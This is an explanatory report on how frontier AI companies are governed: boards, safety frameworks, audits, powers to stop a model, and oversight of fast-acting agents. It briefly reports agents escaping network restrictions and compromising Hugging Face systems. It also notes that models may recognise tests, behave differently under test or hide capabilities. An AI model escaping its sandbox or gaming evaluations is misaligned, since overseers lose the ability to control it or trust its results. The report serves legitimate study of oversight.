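# Independent review of frontier AI companies, and oversight of AI that acts faster than people can decide

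## How a frontier AI company is controlled, and what counts as a check

A frontier AI company, or frontier developer, trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as "frontier" if it is no more than a year behind the best, so the group changes as the technology advances. These companies mostly decide for themselves when a model is safe enough to use or sell. They do so through internal governance, meaning the boards, committees, teams and written rules a developer uses to control its own decisions. Many have also published a safety framework, a policy that states which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it does when it finds them.

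Brundage and colleagues point out that cars, aircraft and food often get stricter outside inspection than AI does. Concern grew in 2026 after an incident involving agents, which are AI systems that take a series of actions with tools, such as running code, with little human direction. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents in OpenAI's internal training and testing got past network restrictions and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside reviewers work inside their companies.

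### One model, from training to release

Developers first gather and clean a huge number of examples, then pre-train a model on them. Pre-training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Post-training then shapes the raw model for use, partly through reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards outputs it wants and penalises outputs it does not. Engineers add filters, web access and other software, and the company deploys the result. Deployment is external when customers or the public can use the model, and internal when the developer uses it for its own work, often before any public release.

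While developing GPT-6 Astra, which it released on 3 September 2026, OpenAI itself chose to pause some of the training, set the conditions for restarting and judged that it had met them. The pause lasted two weeks and followed the Hugging Face break-in, in which Astra had played no part. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company used the pause to tighten network controls and monitoring. It held back a large reinforcement-learning run for future versions until 28 August.

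Before OpenAI could use Astra internally, the model next had to pass a "blocking" alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as people intend. After a period of restricted use, it became more widely available to staff as a coding agent. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), software monitored all of its work with tools and paged employees who could stop a job. Outsiders see very little of internal deployment at any developer, and *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) said that governance of it "appears absent". Astra's controls are newer and look like real progress, though the description of them comes from OpenAI.

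On 7 August OpenAI said that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, and that it would slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra met the threshold, meaning that with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The evidence came from automated benchmarks and expert-led tests. Under OpenAI's safety framework, an internal advisory group weighs such evidence, the company's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

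Outside testers had brief access to Astra before its release. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed to five business days and received four. According to the standard it follows, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20, NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports. SecureBio could share its findings, but OpenAI decided whether to launch.

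Checks have continued since the model's release. Classifiers, programs that sort activity into permitted and suspect, now monitor the model's reasoning and actions and stop work that looks unauthorised. A ChatGPT user may have to review a paused action before it continues, but if a business is using the model through its own software, the task stops.

OpenAI made the decision at each of these steps, largely on evidence from its own staff. The checks did have an effect, since they delayed parts of the development of the company's most capable model. But Axios got the August news from OpenAI, so even the public record of the delay depends on the company's own account.

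### The usual bodies

Companies differ in the details, but a few bodies are common. The chief executive runs the company and settles most conflicts between speed and caution. A safety team designs and runs the tests. Its members know the model well, but they work for the executives whose launches their findings can delay. Brundage and colleagues describe the resulting pressure on such teams to narrow a test or sign off early.

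An internal advisory group reads the test results and makes a recommendation. Ideally it follows a deployment decision protocol, which *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes as the procedure that determines whether, how and on what conditions a company releases a system. A good protocol leaves a written record of the reasons for going ahead, so that someone can later judge whether they were sound.

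The board of directors sits above the chief executive and can usually dismiss him or her, but it depends heavily on the information managers choose to give it. One remedy is internal audit, which *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) defines as a function inside the company that examines its risk controls and reports directly to the board. A Lawfare article argues that board-level safety oversight alone has proved ineffective, and that a company also needs checks within its teams and a body that can override the chief executive.

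OpenAI and Anthropic each formed a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose alongside profit, under Delaware law. The law requires the directors to balance that purpose against the shareholders' financial interests and the interests of other people the company affects, but does not say how. Some AI companies also give power over the company to a separate group, not chosen by investors, to protect its mission. Such a group can be independent and still use its power badly. EIN Presswire's *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, the summary of a paper on OpenAI and Anthropic, warns that it can do too much as well as too little, and uses Ben & Jerry's as an example. The ice cream company had independent directors with a mandate to protect its social mission against its owner, Unilever. In 2021 they announced that the company would not renew its Israeli licence.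 Unilever lost billions in market value in the fight that followed, and in 2022 it gave the licensee what it needed to keep selling there permanently, the opposite of what the directors wanted.

### Four powers

People call many things a "check" on an AI company, but what the checker can do varies widely. A checker may have one or more of four powers: to see what the company is doing, to advise it, to publish findings and to stop it from acting.

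The power to see is access to information that the company does not publish, such as test logs, incident reports or a model still in internal use. The other powers depend on it, since nobody can object to a risk they don't know about. The power to advise lets a reviewer, such as an internal advisory group or a consultant, give a view to the decision-maker, who can overrule it. The power to publish lets a reviewer tell people outside the company, such as customers, regulators, journalists or possible recruits, who may then put pressure on the company. In Tech Policy Press' *What AI Companies Can Learn From the Oversight Board*, members of the Oversight Board, the body that reviews Meta's decisions on user content, urge AI developers to consider independent bodies that take specific decisions and publish their reasoning.

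The power to stop is the power to halt a training run, a release or an agent already at work, whether or not the company agrees. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare it to a rocket launch, where the controllers poll every station and a single "no-go" holds the countdown without anyone having to win an argument first. They complain that outside evaluators of frontier AI can look and warn but cannot stop anything, and that no laboratory has yet described who outside the company could.

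In practice, a person may hold one of these powers without the others. An engineer on call may be able to halt a job in seconds but have no right to tell the public why, while an outside evaluator may be free to publish but unable to impose a delay. A power to stop can also exist mostly on paper. Rosenbacke and colleagues would treat one that nobody has used or tested as only a claim, and would ask for a test under independent observation. The power also requires both a switch that works and a person with the information, authority and time to use it.

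There is already a political fight over who outside an AI company should have the power to stop its work. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin attacks a draft federal bill that Anthropic had circulated, which would require one cabinet secretary to persuade one court before the government could halt training.

### Tests, audits and how long a finding lasts

An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. The evaluator gives the model questions or scenarios and studies its responses to learn, for example, whether it can write a working cyberattack or lies about having finished a task. An audit uses non-public evidence to check an organisation's claims and practices against a standard. In a restaurant, tasting the soup would be an evaluation, while asking for the refrigerator's temperature log and checking it against the hygiene code would be an audit.

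Testing a model and reviewing a company's paperwork can each miss what the other catches. Reviewers can learn little from good test results about whether the company guards the model against theft or listens to staff who raise concerns. Good paperwork is little help in predicting how the model will behave in an unfamiliar setting. Researchers told NPR that test results also often fail to predict behaviour in the real world, and that models are getting better at recognising a test and may behave differently during one. Brundage and colleagues add that confidence in an audit depends on how much the auditor had to take on trust. They propose four levels of assurance. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and nobody can yet do audits at the top two.

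Review before release happens once, when its findings can most easily change the launch. Continuous review goes on while people use the system. The difference matters because companies keep changing a model, its software and its permissions, so a conclusion that was right at release can mislead within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues propose combining deep periodic reviews of things that change slowly, such as governance, with extra reviews after a major release or serious incident and automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest. Astra shows why a single review isn't enough. Within a month of launch, OpenAI had corrected some of the system card's health results, updated some of its alignment tests and added a reminder that observing no failures does not establish that the system is reliable across settings.

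### Independence, speed and a claim to test

A review is independent when the party under review cannot change the findings by choosing, paying, limiting or silencing the reviewer. A football referee whom the home team paid and could replace at half-time would not be independent, even if he kept his formal powers. Independent review of AI means review by people over whom the developer has no such control, and real arrangements only partly meet that standard. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, said in one of its reports that it takes no payment from AI companies. It also disclosed that access to unreleased models and free use of products give it a reason to stay on good terms with them, as NPR notes. For software that could endanger astronauts, NASA has a stricter rule that a separate team must check it, under separate managers and on a separate budget.

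A decision cycle is the time it takes to notice an event, decide what to do, and respond effectively. A driver who sees a child run into the road goes through one while the car, at 50 kilometres an hour, travels about 14 metres every second. Organisations take longer. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, OpenAI's engineers saw some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July, so noticing alone took about two months, if that includes understanding what they had seen.

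A system works at machine speed when it completes consequential actions within one human decision cycle. Stock exchanges face this problem because prices can fall faster than people can think, so they set in advance the level at which trading halts. Machine speed is relative to how quickly people respond. An agent that deletes forty files before anyone reads the first alert is working at machine speed, and so is a much slower agent if its overseers take two months to react. A company can close the gap by responding faster or by slowing or restricting the system.

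Governance is one-dimensional when its several checks all depend on the same people, money or information, so that one failure can disable them together. Similarly, if a house's smoke alarm, burglar alarm and telephone all run off one fuse, a blown fuse disables all three.

The claim that frontier developers are governed this way could be wrong. In its favour, the safety team, the advisory group and the board may all rely on the same internal test results, and the chief executive may control the careers of the people who produce them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published frameworks of twelve companies and found that most do not make clear who has the final decision or a veto. However, the study measures what companies wrote down, and their actual practice may be better or worse. The evidence against the claim includes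 the guardians who can override investors, and a delay to Astra that OpenAI's own framework required. The claim may also be only partly true. For example, a board might have members whom the chief executive cannot remove and still know only what the chief executive's staff tell it. Strong evidence against the claim would be a check that has its own information, secure funding and protected members, and that has blocked something the leadership wanted to do.

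This raises three questions, which call for different kinds of evidence. The first is whether a developer's internal checks are really separate from one another. Theory can predict when relying on the same thing should make them fail together, company documents show who formally holds which power, and the record of past decisions shows what happened when people tried to use those powers. The second is what independence would require. Other industries have decades of experience with auditors paid by the companies they audit, laws and proposals set out what a reviewer of AI would need, and trials of outside review have begun to show what companies will actually grant. The third is whether oversight can keep pace with AI that acts at machine speed. The useful evidence comes from timed observations of agents in real use and from experiments with automated overseers, which are software that checks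 another AI system's actions or outputs and may block them or call a person.

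## What theory says about dependent checks and slow responses

The argument for separate checks starts from an old legal rule that nobody should judge their own case. People who gain from a decision tend to judge it poorly, even when they are honest. Schuett (2024), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, points out that the people who build a model often test it too. Because they want to release the model, they may unknowingly play down a worrying result.

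James Madison gave the best-known answer in 1788, when he defended the separation of powers in the proposed US Constitution. He argued that if each branch could resist the others, the country would not have to count on any of them being virtuous. In Federalist No. 51 he wrote that this requires the members of each branch to have as little say as possible in appointing the members of the others, and to depend on them as little as possible for their pay. An overseer can also depend on the overseen for information, which weakens the check, as when a judge hears only from the prosecutor.

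Sawaf (2026), in *The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance*, goes further, claiming that a company overseeing its own AI isn't governing it, just as a football team that officiates its own match isn't refereeing. This is partly a dispute about a word. A company that tests its model, finds a problem and delays the release has reduced a risk, whatever we call it. Sawaf's better argument is that when an AI system judges its own behaviour, whatever corrupts the system can also corrupt the judgment, so the two fail together. Sawaf allows that self-evaluation can work if the evaluator fails for different reasons from the thing it evaluates, which leaves room for good internal checks at a company if they meet that condition.

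Economists describe the same weakness as a principal-agent problem. A principal relies on an agent (here a person, not an AI system) to act for it, but the agent knows more and may want something different. In Schuett's account, the board of directors is the principal and the executives are the agents. Outside directors work only part-time, and the executives who brief them may tell them what they want to hear. The board therefore needs a source of information that the executives don't control.

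### The three lines and internal audit

Most listed companies, and banks especially, try to provide an independent check through the "three lines" model of risk management, which the Institute of Internal Auditors publishes. The first line is the operating teams, who make and sell the product and are responsible for its risks. The second is the risk function, whose specialists help and challenge those teams. The third is internal audit, which takes no part in running the business and reports to the board, usually through its audit committee. External auditors and regulators stand outside all three.

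At an AI company, research and product teams would form the first line and a safety or risk team the second. The safety team can't easily also do the auditors' job, because it would have to judge tests it had designed. As Schuett explains the difference, the chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and the chief audit executive tells it how far to trust the chief risk officer.

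Schuett suggests that a frontier developer's internal auditors start with the evaluations. They could ask which dangerous capabilities nobody has tested for, and sit in on the meetings where a model's builders interpret their own results. They could also try to predict later results from early ones, to learn how well the tests generalise. With enough expertise, they might check whether a model can hide its capabilities. To test security, they could hire outside hackers to attack the company's systems.

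Internal auditors would also check whether the company follows its own safety framework. A pause is very expensive, so the people involved have strong reasons to conclude that the safeguards are good enough. The auditors could read the documents, interview staff and attend meetings to find out whether anyone had done more than complete the paperwork. Schuett also proposes making them a contact point for whistleblowers, which internal auditors usually aren't. An engineer who thought a model was dangerous could then reach the board without going through the manager who wanted to release it.

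*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* divides audits into three levels. Audits of the model give the most direct evidence about dangerous capabilities, but they cost the most and go out of date fastest. Audits of the surrounding systems test whether access controls, monitoring and incident response work in live use. Audits of governance, which cover release decisions, escalation and who can override whom, are cheaper and their findings stay current for longer.

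The case for doing all this inside the company rests on a gap in what outsiders check. According to the same paper, outside testers examine particular capabilities and certifiers examine security, but there is little evidence that anyone checks how well the whole company controls its risks or follows its framework. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI adds some pressure. Companies that sign it must assign responsibility for assessing how they manage systemic risks and report the results to the board or an equivalent body, though they don't have to use internal auditors. The paper also cites an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, which means roughly three would come out between annual audits. It therefore considers rapid reviews and continuous auditing alongside the yearly cycle.

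As of 2024, no frontier developer seemed to have an internal audit function, according to Schuett, who relied on public information. The evidence that one would help comes from other industries, where studies associate internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention. Internal audit may not be the cause, though, because well-run companies may be more likely to hire good auditors.

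Schuett acknowledges that internal audit slows things down, that few people know both auditing and AI, and that senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors who are supposed to be independent of them. Even auditors who resist that influence still work for the company, so internal audit can make a board better informed, but it is not independent review.

### Protecting the people who check

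Making such staff hard to dismiss can help them resist pressure. *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) borrows this idea from American agencies such as the Federal Reserve, whose governors serve staggered 14-year terms and can be removed by the president only for cause. The Fed also funds itself with interest from the government securities it owns, so Congress can't punish it by cutting its budget.

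Caputo contrasts this with OpenAI's safety framework as of October 2024. The chief executive appointed the internal advisory group after consulting the board, its members rotated every year, and the framework didn't protect them from removal. The board relied on that group and the safety team below it to learn about dangers. The chief executive therefore controlled the membership of the groups meant to help the board challenge the chief executive.

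He proposes three changes. The board would ratify appointments to these groups, their members would have protection against removal, and a fund that didn't depend on the company's growth would pay for their work. These match Madison's worries about appointment and pay quite closely. The fund would leave one incentive in place, though, because a safety researcher who owned shares in the company would still gain from a successful launch. (Experiments with auditors in other industries have tested how much pay matters.)

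Caputo concedes that protected safety staff would add friction and take money away from useful products. He also notes that US courts have been turning against independent agencies since the Supreme Court's decision in *Seila Law v. CFPB*, partly because such agencies get in the way of an energetic executive. A company could still write the protections into its own rules, but they would be only as strong as the board behind them. OpenAI's board removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he returned within days and the board was replaced. Caputo takes this as a sign that institutions alone might not be enough, and thinks outside regulation would still be necessary.

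### What shared failure does to three checks

Suppose that a safety team, an advisory group and a board each miss 20% of serious problems. If they fail independently, all three miss the same problem 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). Now suppose that in 10% of cases a common cause disables all three, perhaps because a manager left a bad test result out of the report they all read, and that they fail independently in the rest. The joint miss rate is then 10.7% (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.008), more than thirteen times as high.

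The numbers are invented, but they are useful for comparing remedies.

| Arrangement | Problems that every check misses |
|---|---|
| Three independent checks, each missing 20% | 0.8% |
| The same three, with a common cause in 10% of cases | 10.7% |
| Add a fourth check that the common cause also disables | 10.1% |
| Keep three checks but halve what each misses otherwise | 10.1% |
| Keep three checks but halve the common cause | 5.8% |
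| Add a fourth check that misses half of all problems but doesn't share the common cause | 5.4% |

If all the committees read the same report, adding more cannot bring the share of problems they all miss below 10%. A rather poor reviewer with separate information helps much more than an excellent one without it. The common cause raises each check's own miss rate to 28%, but that explains little of the result. Even if each check missed only 20% overall, with half of those misses coming from the common cause, about 10.1% of problems would get past all three.

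A more serious weakness of the model is that separate people with separate information can still miss the same problem because it is hard to find. An AI system that behaves well whenever it detects a test could fool every reviewer who relies on tests, whoever pays them. The arithmetic also equates finding a problem with stopping it, but reviewers who can only advise may be unable to stop the problems they find.

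Adding reviewers also has drawbacks. If three reviewers can each block a release, and each independently blocks 5% of safe ones by mistake, together they will block about 14% of safe releases. Reviewers may also relax when they know that others are looking. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) applied their framework for human oversight to a hiring system with two official overseers. They found that the overseers' duties overlapped enough that each might leave the work to the other. If reviewers' mistakes are independent, three careless reviewers who each miss half of all problems let 12.5% through, while two careful ones who each miss 20% let through 4%.

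Boards can also suffer from too many reports, which Schuett calls "assurance fatigue". The standard remedy is to coordinate the reviewers so that they use the same terms, share information and submit joint reports. This saves effort and can reveal gaps, but if the reviewers pool their evidence to avoid duplicating work, one bad piece of evidence can mislead them all. A company could reasonably coordinate which subjects its reviewers cover while letting some of them collect their own evidence.

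### When the overseer understands less than the overseen

Checks can also fail together because of a limitation in the overseers themselves. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) asks what happens to checks when what they govern is far more capable than the people overseeing it. He uses a central bank as an example of a capability gap that people can manage. The bank may explain its decisions badly, but legislators can still question its officials and governments can eventually replace them, so one weak check doesn't ruin the others. These checks all work because outsiders, with help from their own economists, can judge whether the bank is doing its job.

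Rost then imagines a superintelligent AI system with a limited role in government. If nobody could follow its reasoning, publishing or questioning that reasoning would help little, and its overseers wouldn't know when to impose a sanction. All three checks would fail together because the overseers didn't understand the system. That lack of understanding would be the common cause in the arithmetic above, and it would operate more often as the gap between the system's reasoning and what its overseers could follow widened.

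Rost's argument is conceptual, with no measurements, and concerns a system that doesn't exist. Rost also assumes a single AI system, and accepts that several systems checking one another might change the result. An overseer also may not need to match the system it oversees, and Rost cites evidence that weaker supervisors can partly oversee stronger models.

Rost's *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) looks for the same pattern in existing arrangements. It rates each on six questions, such as whether anyone outside can correct the system and whether the people it affects can contest its decisions. US regulation of medical AI gets one rating of "strained" or "failing", software that helps judges with sentencing and the EU's AI Act get three each, the UK's AI Security Institute gets four, and the voluntary commitments of frontier developers get all six.

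The voluntary commitments cover the most capable models and are the weakest institution in the sample. But oversight doesn't always weaken as AI becomes more capable. The medical regulator oversees more sophisticated systems than the courts do and scores better, probably because it has legal powers and decades of practice. Rost says that the sample can't separate the effect of capability from the effect of legal powers and experience, and offers the pattern only as a hypothesis. The analyst who designed the framework also gave all the ratings.

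The paper's distinction between kinds of secrecy is useful even without the ratings. When a company hides a simple formula as a trade secret, a court can order disclosure and experts can read the formula. Disclosure helps much less when a model changes its behaviour under test, or when a company writes, runs and marks its own tests. Rost adds that a regulator can order a shutdown without understanding how a system works. A capability gap may therefore weaken the power to stop a system less than the power to advise, although somebody still has to know when to order a shutdown.

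### Access against independence

An outside reviewer is freer to criticise a company than an employee is, but knows less about its models than the company's own experts and may see only what the company chooses to show.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* describes trade-offs between access, secrecy and independence. Auditors do better work with access to code, logs and test results, but each extra person with access makes a leak more likely. An in-house team reduces that danger but looks less independent than an outside firm. The paper describes advantages of a mixed arrangement, in which a chief audit executive inside the company brings in outside specialists and gives each the access their task requires. Secure rooms and temporary access would help protect the company's secrets, though the company would still decide whom to let in.

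Sawaf argues that reviewers don't have to choose between access and independence. Financial auditors, bank supervisors and drug regulators all work from outside and still have extensive access to the organisations they examine. This is a good reply, and it suggests that the trade-off is sharpest when access depends on the company's permission, because a reviewer who needs permission for the next visit has a reason to be lenient in the current report. A legal right of access would remove much of that pressure. But it would not make secrets any safer, and outsiders might still depend on the company's engineers to explain what they see.

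For AI, Sawaf proposes a separate "judgment layer" between a model and its users. Someone other than the developer would run it under rules set by public authorities. It would inspect everything passing in either direction, fast enough to act before a response or action took effect. Nobody has tested the design, and Sawaf leaves the technical details and empirical evaluation to later work.

Sawaf argues that serious oversight must reach the reasoning inside a model, but the layer as described monitors only the model's inputs and outputs. It sits between the model and its users, so it isn't clear how it would cover a model still in training. If it became the main safeguard, a fault in it could let through everything it was meant to catch.

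### How delay turns into harm

Even a well-informed and independent overseer can be too late. A simple model gives the cost of delay:

Harm before a stop = rate of harmful action × (time to notice + time to decide + time to act)

Gaube and colleagues describe oversight as a similar loop, in which people monitor a system, assess the risk, decide what to do and intervene. Each stage can fail. The right information may arrive late, or the person watching may overlook or misread it. Someone who understands the danger may lack permission to act or a workable way to do so.

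Suppose an agent wrongly deletes two files a minute. Its overseers take 40 minutes to notice, 15 to decide what to do and 5 to stop it, so it deletes 120 files. Different remedies change different numbers in this calculation.

| Remedy | What it changes | Files lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 120 |
| Automated alerts | Time to notice falls from 40 minutes to 5 | 50 |
| An engineer on call may stop the agent without asking | Time to decide falls from 15 minutes to 1 | 92 |
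| A stop switch that staff have practised using | Time to act falls from 5 minutes to 1 | 112 |
| A limit on how fast the agent can delete files | Rate falls from two a minute to one | 60 |

The best remedy depends on which step of the response takes longest. In the Hugging Face case, noticing took about two months, so a better switch alone would have made little difference. An agent ten times as fast as the slow one would delete 20 files a minute, and its overseers would lose 1,200 files without any remedy. With the alerts, the on-call authority and the practised switch all in place, they would still lose 140, slightly more than they lost to the slow agent with no remedies. At some speed, people can no longer respond quickly enough and have to restrict in advance what the agent may do.

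The formula holds only if harm builds up steadily, and often it won't. A single action can do permanent damage, for example if an agent publishes the files that make up a secret model. Stopping the agent a minute later can't undo that, so only a safeguard that works before the action can help. Harm can also accelerate. If a malicious program doubles its copies every ten minutes, there will be 64 times as many after an hour's delay.

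Cutting the time people take to decide can also make the decision worse. Requiring a person to approve each dangerous action should prevent harm altogether, but only if the person considers each one. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) cites reports of military officers who approved the outputs of AI targeting systems in as little as 20 seconds, mainly to confirm a demographic characteristic and without examining how the system had chosen. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that approval is largely a formality unless reviewers have usable evidence, enough time to weigh it, and the power to change what happens. It suggests limiting what a system can do without further permission, so that people focus on the decisions with the largest consequences.

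Gaube and colleagues add that people are bad at watching passively for long periods, and that real-time human oversight may be infeasible for systems of many interacting agents. Their framework also has slower layers, in which developers study patterns over days or weeks and then retrain or redesign the system. This can lower the rate of harm later, but it doesn't recover the files already lost.

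*Delegation Without Living Governance* (2026) makes a more sweeping claim, that rules written in advance and accountability after the fact both fail once AI makes decisions at machine speed. It draws on two founders of cybernetics, the study of control and feedback. Norbert Wiener showed that late feedback leads to poor control, which supports the delay model. The paper also says that Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety requires a regulator to be as fast as the system it regulates. But the law is about variety, the range of responses available to a regulator, and doesn't set a speed.

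The paper is conceptual, and its one practical example is an anonymised, illustrative case. Its claim about rules is too strong, because a stock exchange's trading halt is a rule written in advance, and it works at machine speed because a computer applies it. But such a rule will miss dangers that nobody foresaw, and an investigation afterwards can't undo the damage. The paper proposes continuous oversight while the system runs, but at these speeds software would have to do much of that work, and that software could fail for the same reasons as the system it monitors.

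## What the companies' own documents say about who can stop a model

Charters, agreements with public officials, share prospectuses and safety frameworks contain a lot of information about who appoints a developer's reviewers, who pays for their work, and what they are allowed to see and stop.

### OpenAI's two boards

OpenAI consists of a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, and a company it controls, OpenAI Group PBC, which builds and sells the models. They took this form in October 2025, after the attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the plan and obtained commitments. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the Foundation's board alone appoints the company's directors, and it can also remove them.

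The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee holds the power over particular models. It can require safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. A contract also gives it an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security. On these questions, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI as capable as people at most tasks) benefits all of humanity. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests, which directors of a public benefit corporation must normally take into account.

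The memorandum is less clear about models that OpenAI hasn't released. It mentions halting a release, but not halting a training run or taking a model away from OpenAI's own staff. The committee oversees "model development and deployment", so its right of approval may well cover both. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of the restructuring, has asked OpenAI to publish the wording of the contract and the September 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority. The Foundation must notify California's attorney general before materially changing the committee's powers, but the memorandum doesn't mention any power for the attorney general to block the change.

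The committee is more separate from management than it used to be. When the board created it in May 2024, OpenAI (2024) listed the chief executive, Sam Altman, among its members, and the committee could only make recommendations. Its chair, Zico Kolter, is now barred from serving on the company's board. The memorandum doesn't extend that rule to the committee's other members, and until September 2026 Kolter was the only Foundation director who wasn't also a company director. Bret Taylor chairs both boards. The Foundation's directors can dismiss the company's directors, but the two groups are largely the same people.

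The attorneys general of Delaware and California both wanted the OpenAI Foundation to have a second director who sat only on its board within a year. In September 2026 the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and has since worked on testing models for the US government. He joined the Safety and Security Committee and became a non-voting observer on the company's board. His appointment seems to satisfy Delaware's terms. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) calls for at least two Foundation directors, including the committee's chair, who don't serve on the company's board. California requires "at least one current NFP director" besides the chair to serve only on the nonprofit's board, and a strict reader could take "current" to mean someone who was already a director in October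 2025.

Christiano can probably judge a technical report better than most directors, but the committee still depends on the company for the report. The committee's chair may attend the company's board meetings, and receives everything the board regularly sees plus any other safety information the board gets. If executives leave something out of the board's papers, the chair won't see it either.

In principle, the committee could have its own researchers with access to OpenAI's models. The memorandum obliges the company to give the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board decides if the two disagree about what is reasonable. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee had any dedicated staff in September, although the Foundation had hired people to make grants.

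The Foundation also owns a stake in OpenAI that Not For Private Gain values at close to $200 billion. A delay that lowered OpenAI's value would shrink the Foundation's endowment. The committee's members have a duty to disregard this, but it would be hard to prove that they hadn't. Not For Private Gain also points out that two directors who recently joined both boards run companies that are OpenAI customers.

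### Two frameworks for one company

Below the boards, OpenAI has two safety frameworks. It last revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, and in May 2026 it added a Frontier Governance Framework to show how it complies with new laws in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The two frameworks differ in ways that matter to anyone trying to stop a model.

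| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Harm it is meant to prevent | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Severe harm, including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
| Models in internal use | Covered | Covered in some cases, where a model might get around oversight |
| A model reaches the most dangerous level | Further development stops | OpenAI withholds the model if the remaining risk is unacceptable |
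| Outside testers | OpenAI works with them | OpenAI "may" ask for their input |
| The internal Safety Advisory Group | Judges whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether safeguards are enough | Makes recommendations |

Not For Private Gain calls the newer framework a watered-down version of the older one. The newer framework is weaker on internal use, outside testing and halting development, but it counts much smaller disasters and covers manipulation and loss of control more explicitly. It is also the one OpenAI can be penalised for breaking under Californian law, so OpenAI's more demanding promises on those three subjects are in the document that is harder to enforce.

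Neither framework stops a model automatically when it gets a particular test result. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, test results inform a "holistic judgment" about whether a model has crossed a threshold. Judgment helps when a test is badly designed, and OpenAI says that it has sometimes treated a model as dangerous merely because it couldn't rule the danger out. But this approach also gives whoever makes the judgment a lot of discretion. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes a similar complaint about the older document. That document doesn't specify how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work, so the reviewer thinks it isn't much of a commitment.

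OpenAI also controls the rules. Its executives, its safety leaders or the advisory group can propose a change to the newer framework, and its legal department runs the process. The Safety and Security Committee and the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited see material changes "for oversight", but neither has a stated right to vote on them. OpenAI Ireland Limited, whose board oversees these risks for EU purposes, is itself part of the OpenAI group. OpenAI promises to publish material changes, and its reasons for them, within 30 days.

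OpenAI doesn't seem to have changed the substance of either framework since September 2026. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) lists two edits to the newer one's web page on 10 September, a removed loading indicator and a reformatted title. In August OpenAI said it was preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), but it doesn't appear to have published one by early December. The existing version predates the two-board structure. It also leaves the safeguards for a "critical" model to a future update, which OpenAI had not written when it declared Astra critical.

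OpenAI's controls over unreleased models are now stronger than anything in its Frontier Governance Framework. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a post OpenAI published in November, describes a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to internal use, and another before it goes to customers. OpenAI also now monitors every internal deployment that uses tools. But decisions at each stage "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and "overseen" by the board committee, and an outsider can't tell from that wording whether anyone beyond the team in charge has to approve them.

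### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic relies on an unusual shareholder, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the preliminary prospectus it filed in October for its stock market listing, the trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company. Their special stock pays nothing but generally lets them elect and remove a majority of the directors.

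The trust has no direct say over a model, and it cannot dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. If the trustees thought a launch was reckless, they would have to persuade the directors to stop it, or replace the directors they had elected with others who would. That might work in a dispute that lasted months, but it would be a clumsy way to stop a release that was days away.

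The trust's majority can also disappear in practice. As loops explained in *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the board had seven seats in early October and the trust could fill four of them, but one of those four was vacant. That left three directors from the trust and three others, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had the casting vote in a tie. While that seat was empty, the trust's directors could not outvote the others even if they all agreed.

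The founders get their own special share when the company lists. It carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of directors the trust doesn't choose, so public investors can't outvote the founders on these matters however many ordinary shares they buy. Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use the special share for as long as he or she remains, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

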